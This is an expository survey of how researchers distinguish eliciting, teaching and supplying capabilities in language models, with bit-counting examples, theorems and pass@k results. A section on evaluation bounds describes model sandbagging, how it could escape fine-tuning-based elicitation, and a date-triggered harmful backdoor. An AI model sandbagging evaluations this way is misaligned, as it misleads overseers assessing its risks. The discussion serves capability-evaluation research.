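# Learning a task or using an existing capability: formal criteria for telling them apart in AI models

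## The distinction, and six cases that a criterion must sort

In AI research, capability elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has but does not ordinarily show, while teaching means giving the model an ability it lacked. The two are easy to confuse because a model that fails a task will often succeed after someone rewords the question or trains it a little further, and the better score is not enough to tell where the ability came from. Sometimes neither has happened, because the new wording contained the answers.

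Researchers have proposed several formal criteria for telling these situations apart, most of them very recently, but none is generally accepted. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, the field has no agreed definition of "capability", and researchers usually infer a capability from good performance on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions.

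### Models, training and bits

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The text it generates from the prompt is the response. The model's weights, or parameters, are a large set of adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents.

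Further training usually follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the training data are prompts paired with good responses, and each training step adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point. A prompt changes no weights, and its effect ends when the prompt is removed. An "intervention" is anything that someone does to a model to raise its score on a task, including training it, prompting it, or adding surrounding software.

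*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition in which a task consists of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule that scores the response. For school arithmetic, the inputs might be word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overall score is the average over inputs. To estimate it fairly, researchers use a held-out test, a set of questions kept out of the training data.

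Marking answers right or wrong is a coarse measure, and several of the formal criteria use log loss instead. If the model gave the correct answer probability *p*, its loss on that answer is log2(1/*p*) bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The loss is 1 bit if the probability was one half, 3 bits if it was one eighth, and about 0.014 bits if it was 99%. Two people who share the same model can agree on a code that gives likely answers short codewords, and the log loss is then the number of bits one must send to tell the other the correct answer.

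Prompts can change a model's log loss, as training can. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model received increasingly long passages from Wikipedia in its prompt, in each of six languages. Its log loss fell from eight bits per byte, the loss from guessing uniformly among 256 byte values, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte after a million bytes.

### Three explanations of one gain

Suppose that three language models each translate 5 of 100 French sentences correctly, and that after some intervention each translates 90 correctly. The first model received a prompt asking it to imitate a professional translator. This is elicitation, because the intervention brought out a capability the model already had. The second had been trained on almost no French until its developers fine-tuned it on a large set of French sentences with English translations. This is teaching, because the model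 acquired a capability it had lacked. The third received a prompt containing translations of the 100 test sentences. This is supplying, because the intervention contained the answers and the model did little more than copy them.

All three records show a score of 5 before the intervention and 90 after. A score is an average over responses, and it does not depend on whether the information behind a response was already in the weights or came from the intervention.

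Testing on new sentences removes part of the difficulty, because it exposes a model that relies on a list of answers. On a hundred new French sentences, the model with the list drops back to about 5 while the others stay near 90. But this test does not separate elicitation from teaching. It also stops working when the prompt supplies a method rather than answers, because a French–English dictionary helps with new sentences as much as with old ones. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, use nearly the same example, but with single words. They consider asking a model to imitate a professional translator a reasonable way to find out what it can do, but they rule out including a dictionary in the prompt because that effectively provides the capability.

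A model's starting score is also a poor guide to whether it already has a capability. A latent capability is one that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that it may be indistinguishable from an absent one on the basis of demonstrated behaviour alone. More training data can raise accuracy in both cases, so a rising curve does not distinguish them. A low benchmark score can also have causes other than inability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* lists a failure to understand what the user wants, and safety training that suppresses a skill without removing it.

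*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the training method is not a reliable guide to whether a model has been taught something new, which the paper calls "creation". Fine-tuning is not always imitation of the familiar, and reinforcement learning is not always discovery of the new. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model can pass on behaviour that the weaker model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning under a strong penalty for drift may only make an existing behaviour more frequent.

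Prompts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) covers questions that a model answers wrongly in their original wording but correctly in at least one paraphrase. A paraphrase adds no facts, which suggests that the model already had the knowledge but the original wording didn't elicit it. Some of the correct answers may be luck, since each extra paraphrase gives a guessing model another chance to be right.

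### Why the difference matters

Elicitation usually takes little information. *Bits That Count*, a series of fine-tuning experiments on several families of models, found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to elicit much of the model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues explain this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which a model might properly reply "4", "A simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". The model can already produce all of these replies, and a single example shows which sort the task calls for. A single example doesn't help in this way if the model cannot add.

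Parameter counts point in the same direction. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training between thousands and tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap, and modern models have billions of parameters. On their own, these figures show that the gains required training few parameters. They are evidence of elicitation only if teaching the model a new capability would have required training more.

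Anyone assessing how a model could be misused needs to know what resources it would take to make the model perform a dangerous task. An evaluator who mistakes a latent capability for an absent one may report that the model cannot help with such a task when a person with a few good examples and little money could make it do so. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that in numerous cases latent capabilities were discovered only later, sometimes long after a model's release. The opposite mistake is to credit the model with something that was supplied by a large training set or a very informative prompt. This overstates the danger from users who have neither, and it hides the real barrier, which is obtaining that material.

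### The six cases

We can compare criteria fairly by applying each to the same six small cases. Some cases have an obvious verdict, and getting it wrong is strong evidence against a criterion. Others are included because thoughtful people disagree about them.

| Case | Intervention | Intuitive verdict | In dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked skill | A password, given to a model that answers well only when the password appears | Elicitation | No |
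| Phone book | Training on 1,000 names, each with a random seven-digit number | Teaching | Whether a memorised list is a capability |
| Door code | One random four-digit code, in a training example or a line of a prompt | Not elicitation | Whether it is teaching or supplying |
| Answer key | A prompt that lists the test answers | Supplying | No |
| Grammar book | A prompt that describes a language absent from training | None agreed | Yes, throughout |
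| Blank computer | A program for the task, given to a machine that can run any program | Supplying | No |

**Locked skill.** Researchers can train a model to perform badly unless it is given a password. The password is an arbitrary string that contains no information about programming or mathematics, so if the model writes good code as soon as the string appears, the skill must already have been in the weights. The model should still count as using an existing capability when an auditor who does not know the password recovers the skill by fine-tuning on demonstrations, but this case needs more argument because the demonstrations do contain information about the task.

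**Phone book.** Each of the 1,000 entries is one of ten million possible seven-digit numbers, so it carries log2(10,000,000) ≈ 23.25 bits, and the whole book carries about 23,250. No model could have known the numbers before training. If it recites them afterwards with no help from the prompt, it has clearly acquired something. But it is no better than before at guessing a 1,001st person's number, so by some criteria it has learned nothing. Donoway and colleagues' own measure, excess description length, is near zero for random answers because it counts only what carries over to new examples.

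A model can also memorise and learn general rules at the same time, and counting bits helps to separate the two. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses an artificial language in which each string has six words from a vocabulary of 60. A model that has learned nothing about the language needs 6 × log2(60), or 35.44 bits, to encode a string. The grammar allows two word orders and ten words in each position, which makes two million equally likely strings, so a model that has learned the grammar perfectly needs log2(2,000,000), or 20.93 bits. This reduction of about 14.5 bits applies to every grammatical string, including those held out of training. If the model needs fewer than 20.93 bits for strings from its training data, it must have memorised something about those strings beyond the grammar. The phone book has no grammar, so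 the entire reduction there comes from memorisation.

**Door code.** A four-digit code carries log2(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. A criterion that treats a small amount of information as a sign of elicitation would get this case wrong, because the code is random and the model did not have it before training. In principle, a single 32-bit weight can hold the whole code and one example can convey it, so the case resembles the fine-tuning experiments that succeed with very few weights or examples. Any model that can write digits will also hit on the code about once in 10,000 blind guesses, so in a weak sense it could already produce the answer, and this could mislead a criterion too. People may reasonably differ on whether the code was taught or supplied. The training example contains the answer, as an answer key does, but the model keeps the answer after the example is gone.

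**Answer key.** A model given the answer key to a test still has to read each question, find the matching line and copy it, and a very weak model might fail even at that. Passing a chemistry test this way shows that the model can look things up, but not that it knows chemistry.

**Grammar book.** *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* cites a real case in which Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, learned to translate English sentences into Kalamang, a language new to it, from instructional material in its prompt. A person might need several weeks with the same material. One could say the prompt supplied the capability, since it contained all the words and rules of Kalamang and the model's score would collapse without it. One could also say the model learned Kalamang, if only for the length of the prompt, much as a student learns from a textbook.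 Or one could say the prompt elicited a general skill, already produced by pretraining, of working out a language from a description. These answers differ partly because they concern different capabilities, translating Kalamang and learning to translate from a book. Even once the capability is specified, it is hard to say how much a prompt can provide before the capability should be credited to the prompt rather than the model. The model would have to guess the rules if the prompt contained only a dictionary, has less to do if the prompt also contains the rules, and has almost nothing to do if the prompt contains an answer key.

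**Blank computer.** A universal Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, runs any program it is given on an input. With the right program, it will play chess or translate French. The obvious definition of a latent capability, that *some* input makes the system succeed, implies that an empty computer already has these capabilities and that the program elicits them, which nobody thinks is true.

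### What a good criterion should do

A criterion should get the clear verdicts right. It must count the locked skill as elicitation and the answer key and the blank computer as supplying, and it must not count the phone book or the door code as elicitation. Any verdict on the grammar book is acceptable, but the criterion should at least make clear what that verdict depends on.

A criterion should also be measurable. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* says an ideal account of capabilities would allow mathematically rigorous claims about their presence and absence, while being tractable and easy to apply to any model. Absence is harder to establish because one good prompt can prove that a capability is there, but even after a hundred failed prompts, another might work. The survey also distinguishes capabilities that are partly present from those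 that are robustly present. A yes-or-no criterion would poorly describe a model that succeeds one time in five.

A criterion should apply the same standard to training and prompts. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that nearly every major capability now credited to language models was first discovered through prompting, so a criterion that covers only weight changes would leave out much of the subject. A criterion can also go wrong if it relies on the type of intervention alone. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines latent capabilities as those that can be elicited by prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs), and absent capabilities as those that require explicit training. Read literally, this makes Kalamang latent in Gemini 1.5 simply because the grammar was supplied in a prompt. The door code shows the problem most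 clearly, since either a prompt or training can supply the same 13.3 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring prompts, training data and small sets of added weights by their length in bits.

Finally, a criterion must not credit every machine with every capability. This requirement is in tension with the demand for equal treatment. If prompts of any length and content are acceptable tests of what a model can already do, a model that follows instructions well enough begins to resemble the blank computer, and almost every capability counts as latent in it. A criterion therefore has to restrict which interventions are allowed, or count the information they supply against the claim that the model already had the capability.

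## What it means to have a capability that does not show

By the simplest definition, a model has a latent capability if some prompt would make it succeed at the task. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin suggest in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that machine-learning practitioners generally work with a version of this definition, in which a model can do a task if it does so reliably across a range of questions under some set of background conditions. These conditions are everything about the test except the model and the question, such as the wording of the prompt and the rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities.

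The definition is attractive because it distinguishes failing at a task from being unable to do it. An expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries will make mistakes in a badly lit room but still has the ability. A language model's performance also depends on its circumstances. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step raise scores on many tasks, and "jailbreak" prompts get answers from models that refuse the same request in its ordinary form. Because the definition requires reliability, it also excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It has some chance of producing any answer, but under the definition it would have very few abilities.

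### Why "some prompt" is too generous

As the blank computer case showed, this definition has a consequence that nobody accepts. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A system has a capability if some input, placed before the question, makes it answer reliably.
2. A universal computer will carry out any computable task if its input includes a program for that task.
3. A program is an input, and the definition limits neither the length nor the content of inputs.
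4. Therefore a universal computer has every computable capability, even if nobody has written the programs.

The second premise is a mathematical fact, so anyone keeping the definition for language models has to argue that prompting a model is not much like programming a computer. Several theorems about the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, make this difficult. The transformer's central operation is attention, which computes a weighted average of information from different positions in the input.

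Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that a single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, given a suitable prompt for each. Their proof uses a simple imaginary machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction makes the machine move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit in the current cell, or halt. The prompt is a list of these instructions in an alphabet of 23 symbols. The transformer carries them out by writing a chain of thought that records every step, followed by the result.

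The prompt supplies the procedure and the transformer executes it, just as in the blank computer case. The prompt for a function is finite and stays the same for every input, so it cannot list every answer when there are infinitely many inputs. The transformer cannot have memorised all the functions either, because there are infinitely many of them.

The theorem has conditions that no ordinary model meets. Qiu and colleagues constructed the weights directly instead of training them. Their attention mechanism uses only the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models blend information from many. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, although another result shows that precision need only grow with the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. Finally, the chain of thought must be as long as the computation requires, with a bound on the order of *t* log *t* steps of text for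 a task that takes a Turing machine *t* steps.

Other results concern prefixes, which are lists of numbers inserted ahead of the input inside the network and need not correspond to any text a user could type. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function when given the right prefix. For functions that turn one sequence into another, their construction needs a number of layers proportional to the sequence's length. Although the title describes the transformer as pretrained, Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, point out that this and similar proofs rely on particular weights that training is not guaranteed to find or even come close to. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) has a comparable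 restriction, since its theorem about short prompts needs an eight-layer transformer with a special mathematical function in the first layer.

Hsu and Lai show that, for almost every random choice of weights, a network with one attention layer can approximate any function in a broad class when given a suitable list of prompt vectors. The functions must be Hölder continuous, which means they can't change too abruptly, and their inputs must lie in a bounded region with a well-behaved shape.

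Their construction starts from *n* sample points x₁, ..., xₙ at which someone already knows the function's value, at least roughly. Call these values y₁, ..., yₙ. A standard statistical method estimates the function at a new point *x* by averaging the known values, with nearby points counting most:

estimate(*x*) = Σ wᵢ(*x*) yᵢ / Σ wᵢ(*x*), where wᵢ(*x*) = exp(−‖*x* − xᵢ‖² / 2*h*²)

The number *h* sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. Attention also computes an average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai can solve linear equations for the prompt vectors that make the network reproduce this formula. Each vector encodes one sample point and its value.

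The result is less mysterious than it sounds because the prompt contains *n* known answers, and the random network fills in the gaps between them. The prompt may need to be very long. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2α/(2α + *d*)), where *d* is the number of dimensions of the input region and α measures the function's smoothness. With α = 1, reducing the bound to a tenth takes about 32 times as many vectors in one dimension and a million times as many in ten.

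In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the middle of a two-layer transformer at its random starting values. They trained only the layers that turn input symbols into vectors and the layer that turns the final vector into probabilities for the next symbol. This goes further than prompting, because it changes how the network represents every input symbol, but the middle of the network stays unchanged.

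These random networks had a median accuracy of 100% on all four algorithmic tasks in the study when their vectors had 1,024 numbers. The tasks were addition modulo 199 (where sums wrap round to zero at 199), addition of ten-digit numbers, retrieval of a value from earlier in the input, and deciding whether a string of brackets balances. With vectors of 16 numbers, the networks scored 1.3% on modular addition, 26.6% on ten-digit addition, 7.5% on retrieval and 87.3% on brackets. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the wide random networks could already perform the tasks and needed only a suitable encoding of inputs and outputs.

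The bracket task is the clearest case. It has four symbols, and training only the symbol vectors and the output layer was enough for 100% accuracy. Based on the stated dimensions, that is 8,192 trained numbers. Modular addition is less clear because the trained layers hold roughly 400,000 numbers, and training arranged the vectors for the integers in circles, which suits arithmetic that wraps round. Some of the skill may therefore lie in the encoding.

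Zhong and Andreas also had networks memorise a random table, which resembles the phone book. A fully trained network got 80.5% of the entries right and stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter, while a network whose middle layers were left random got 4.5% right and stored 0.41. A random network can apparently provide useful computations, but it does not already contain facts that the right encoding could retrieve.

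These results show that prompting can be programming, as *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* describes it, with the fixed transformer as the interpreter. They do not prove that a commercial model would perform every task if given the right prompt. A definition that credits an untrained network with almost every capability cannot be used to find out what training put into a model.

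One way to partly fix this problem is to state the inputs for which a capability claim holds. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes an approach in which a model has a capability "over" a domain, meaning that its outputs approximately match the desired function on a specified set of inputs. Under this approach, it is true that a blank computer translates French over the domain of inputs that begin with a translation program, but this is harmless because the description of the domain mentions the program. However, the approach does not specify which domain people should mean when they say simply that a model can translate French.

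### What trying means for a model

Harding and Sharadin propose a different fix, adapted from a long tradition in the philosophy of human ability. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. This explains why refusals and accidental successes are poor evidence of whether a model has a capability. For example, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model prints the right answer without adding the numbers.

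A language model may not try to do anything in the sense that people do, so Harding and Sharadin use a weaker notion. A model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. In their behavioural test, the output should change when someone changes the question in a relevant way and stay the same when someone changes only irrelevant details. In the example, replacing 23 with 24 leaves the output at 57, so the output was not an attempt at addition. The evaluator discards such outputs and measures how reliably the model succeeds in the rest. The model has the capability if there is some set of background conditions under which its attempts reliably succeed.

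This account explains the locked skill well. The model probably isn't attempting the task when it answers badly without the password, and it attempts the task and succeeds when given the password. The account also describes ordinary prompting sensibly. Worked examples can make a model attempt the right task, and step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success once it does.

The answer key is a harder case. If it covers only the test questions, a new question will reveal the copying. But if the prompt contains a complete table of two-digit sums, the output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does, so looking up the answer can be mistaken for addition. An evaluator would need to change an entry in the table and check whether the output changes to match. Harding and Sharadin suggest this kind of intervention for the simpler example, where the evaluator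 would change the 57 in the instruction.

I would expect the account to have most trouble with the blank computer, and it does. 

Harding and Sharadin say that requiring the model to try rules out contrived prompts, such as one from which the model merely repeats the answer. This requirement does not rule out a prompt that contains the whole method. Similarly, a computer running a genuine addition program produces correct outputs that are directed at addition by any reasonable test.

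They could reply with their view that when the software around a model becomes especially complex, the combination is better regarded as a new model. The computer and its program would then be a new system that can add, while the blank computer still could not. This seems right, but it depends on how complex the software must be to make a new system, and they give no measure of that.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their behavioural test does not suit translation, because any change to the input may be relevant. We therefore cannot use it to determine whether a model with the Kalamang grammar book in its prompt is translating the language or doing something else that looks like translation. They suggest that such cases may require evidence from inside the model.

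Models that never try also pose a problem. Suppose safety training were so effective that no prompt could make a model attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin consider also requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, as measured by the probability of the outputs that would count as that action. This requirement would make having a capability partly a matter of degree.

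### General and specific abilities

Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A good baseball player has the general ability to hit a home run, but may be unable to hit one off the next pitch. Harding and Sharadin apply a similar distinction to deployed models. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the specific ability to do so in that deployment. It is also possible to have a specific ability without the general one. A vase expert who has only memorised a collection can detect forgeries at an auction house that sells only that collection, but not in general.

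The locked skill is a general ability that a user without the password cannot access. A computer with a chess program loaded has a specific ability to play chess, and the "some prompt" definition wrongly treats this as a general ability of the blank machine. The dispute over Gemini and Kalamang is similar, since it is about whether success with the grammar book is evidence about the model without it.

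The distinction clarifies the disagreement but does not settle it. Some changes in circumstances remove an obstacle, as unwrapping a vase makes it easier to break. Others provide a missing part of the ability, as when someone who has never picked a lock is given a locksmith's tools and instructions. To classify a prompt, we still need to know how much of the ability it provides.

### A bound in place of a definition

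People who assess dangerous models may not need to settle what a capability is. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead uses a practical definition in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be, for example, how many backdoors (hidden security weaknesses) a model inserts into a company's code. The evaluators build a test task that resembles the real one, raise the model's score on it as far as they can, and extrapolate to the deployment.

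When the worry is misuse by people, the bound holds only if the evaluators' team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors may be a fair substitute for lone terrorists, but no team can stand in for the entire research community, which may keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Redwood Research therefore applies the bound to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve.

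The assumptions are more delicate when the model itself might sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Evaluators who rely on prompting assume that they have listed the plausible kinds of underperformance, that training the model to help with every request has removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely. Evaluators who rely on fine-tuning assume that a model that would sandbag on the test would also do so during training, that the training signal penalises this, and that the penalty removes the behaviour.

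Training can fail to reveal a capability that a model already has. If evaluators split ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, the one task on which the model deliberately underperforms may be in the test set, so the model is never trained on it. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can also lower a model's score if the model's best strategy is one that no human would use.

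When fine-tuning is used to set an upper bound on a model's capability, teaching the model something new does little harm, because it makes the bound too high rather than too low. But a bound that includes everything a model could be taught may be too loose to be useful. The Redwood post gives the example of training a model to behave harmfully when it sees the date 2024, which even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn. Evaluators can avoid teaching the answer by making the training tasks less like the test, but this gives the model more opportunity to sandbag only on the test. Deciding how much training to allow therefore requires the distinction between elicitation and teaching that the definition had set aside.

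### Charging for the intervention

A criterion that charges for the intervention needs a currency, and researchers use several.

The simplest budget is a number of samples. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) defines capability as the average of this chance over a set of questions, and treats a question as within the model's reach if *p* exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, one for practical impossibility and a higher one for reliable success. Someone guessing a four-digit door code at random has about a 10% chance of hitting it in 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance in 10,000, so whether the code counts as within reach depends on how many attempts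 are allowed.

Program length is the size of whatever someone adds to the model, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues base their measure of task complexity on it. By this measure, the blank computer's entire chess program counts as an addition. Parameter count is the number of weights that training adjusts, and bits learned are the amount of information that the model absorbs from its training data, as in excess description length. Harding and Sharadin suggest computing power as a further measure. They regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept success after fine-tuning that takes very few resources as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

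These measures can give very different results. In Zhong and Andreas's memorisation test, each trained parameter held seven times as many bits in the ordinary network as in the random network, so the same number of trained parameters represented different amounts of learning. Samples and bits differ even more. An output of probability *p* takes about 1/*p* attempts to appear but only log2(1/*p*) bits to specify, so 20 extra bits correspond to about a million times as many samples.

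A criterion based only on length can also rank two cases in the wrong order. A password of eight random letters carries about 37.6 bits, nearly three times as many as the door code, so the criterion would make the door code look more like an existing capability than the locked skill. The relevant difference is that the password improves the model's answers to any number of programming questions, while the door code answers only one question.

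## Accessible support: could the model already produce the behaviour?

Li and Liu propose to distinguish elicitation from creation by what the model could do in practice before training. A model's accessible support is the set of behaviours it can produce within a stated budget of sampling, search and training. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviours already in this set more frequent, and creation if it adds behaviours to the set.

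Suppose a model solves a geometry problem once in 200 attempts before training and nearly every time afterwards. If the sampling budget allows a few hundred attempts, the training elicited the solution. The training would have created the solution if the original model had failed a million times in a row.

### How a reward changes a model's probabilities

The criterion comes with a mathematical argument that much reinforcement learning can only be elicitation. For a prompt *x*, the base model gives each response *y* a probability p₀(*y*|*x*). Training looks for a new set of probabilities q(*y*|*x*) that maximises

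(average of R(*x*, *y*) under q) − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here R is the reward, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of ln(q/p₀). KL is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point, so β sets how heavily the objective penalises that change.

The new probabilities must add up to 1. Li and Liu impose this condition with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to q(*y*|*x*) to zero gives

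R(*x*, *y*) − β[ln(q(*y*|*x*)/p₀(*y*|*x*)) + 1] − λ = 0

The terms without *y* only affect the overall scale, so the solution is

q(*y*|*x*) = p₀(*y*|*x*) exp(R(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*)

where Z(*x*) is the sum of p₀ exp(R/β) over all responses. In other words, ideal training takes the base model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that depends on the reward, and rescales.

The same formula appears in physics, where a system at temperature T that minimises its free energy occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). If energy is the negative of reward, β corresponds to T. A high β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a low β concentrates probability on the best-rewarded responses. Li and Liu at one point call β the inverse of temperature, but in their formula it acts as the temperature.

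Training can turn a model that nearly always fails into one that nearly always succeeds just by reweighting answers it could already give. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly with probability 0.1%, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 1, ideal training raises the probability to only 0.27%. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability becomes 96%. If the starting probability were one in a billion, the same β would raise it only to about one in 45,000.

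Supervised fine-tuning fits the formula too. The reward that would turn the base model's probabilities into those of the demonstrations is β ln(p_demo/p₀). This reward is finite as long as the base model gives the demonstrated response some probability. If p₀ is zero, the reward is infinite, and describing training as reweighting no longer makes sense.

### Basins, tails and barriers

Li and Liu distinguish four regimes. Behaviours in a "basin" are ones the base model already produces under ordinary sampling, such as answering politely or in a given format. If demonstrations cover the behaviour well, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both stabilise it and should give similar results.

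Behaviours in a "tail" are rare but appear under repeated sampling. Reinforcement learning often looks most impressive here, because a reward can pick out the rare successes, while ordinary demonstrations may not contain them. Li and Liu still count this as elicitation. They say a fair comparison would be fine-tuning on samples selected by a checker, which uses the same information.

Other behaviours lie behind a "barrier", because the model must complete a series of unlikely steps to succeed. If a proof needs ten steps and the model finds each with probability 0.1, it will write the whole proof on average once in ten billion attempts. If a program checks each step and keeps the correct ones, the model needs only about 100 attempts at single steps in all. Search, tools, or rewards for intermediate steps can therefore make a behaviour reachable when a reward for the final answer could not,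 and Li and Liu treat such gains as discovery.

In the unsupported regime, the base model assigns the behaviour zero probability, so a reward has nothing to amplify. The model needs new information or a different learning process to produce it.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

The usual test for a tail is the sampling measure described earlier, known as pass@*k*: the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, averaged over a set of questions. Drawing exactly *k* samples gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* would include at least one of them:

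pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

At a success probability of 0.001, pass@1 is 0.1% and pass@1000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. But a user with 1,000 samples still has to pick out the right one. Choosing among 1,000 possibilities takes log2(1,000), or about 10 bits, of information, which has to come from another source, such as a program that tests code. Someone who can't tell a correct chemical procedure from a wrong one gains little from a model that is right once in a thousand times.

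A more serious weakness of pass@k is that guessing can inflate it. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that picks at random has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. By the second measure, it would count as able to answer almost every question, though it knows nothing about the subject.

### Does reinforcement learning extend a base model?

Researchers have used pass@*k* mostly to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code and rewards the model only if the result is correct. This method produced many of the recent gains in models' mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way with the models they started from, on mathematics, programming and questions about images.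 Both versions received the same prompts, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per question.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The gap also widened with longer training. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the scores on held-out competition problems were:

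| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Results on individual problems showed the same pattern. The base model solved 23 of 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at least once. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the model find its existing solutions more often without adding new ones. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on the reasoning of a stronger model outperformed its base model at every *k*. Li and Liu's terms for these two results would be elicitation for the reinforcement learning and creation for the fine-tuning.

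Guessing could explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would give a pass@1024 of 64%. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model answered 25 questions correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had correct reasoning. The same was true of five of the six hardest AIME questions, excluding one unclear case. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. So the base models' lead at large *k* isn't just luck, though it is hard to say how much of it is luck when answers are numerical and *k* is very large.

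Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose measuring repeated success instead. Their Cover@τ is the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@*k* is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights *k*(1 − τ)^(*k*−1). At *k* = 256, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 2%, so pass@256 barely measures reliability.

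On one set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, the base model reached a pass@*k* of 100% after 8,192 attempts, but its coverage fell quickly once the threshold rose above a few percent. Across five kinds of problem that differed from the training data, the base model solved 14.9% of questions at a threshold of 20% and 1.1% at a threshold of 80%. The best trained model solved 33.6% and 23.3% at the same thresholds.

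These figures show that training made the models much more reliable, but they do not show that it created new abilities. A model that could already solve a question 5% of the time would also cross the 80% threshold if training raised its success rate to 90%. To check whether a model already had an ability, Cover@τ is more useful with a threshold just above the rate of lucky guesses, because it then excludes those guesses but still counts questions the model rarely solves.

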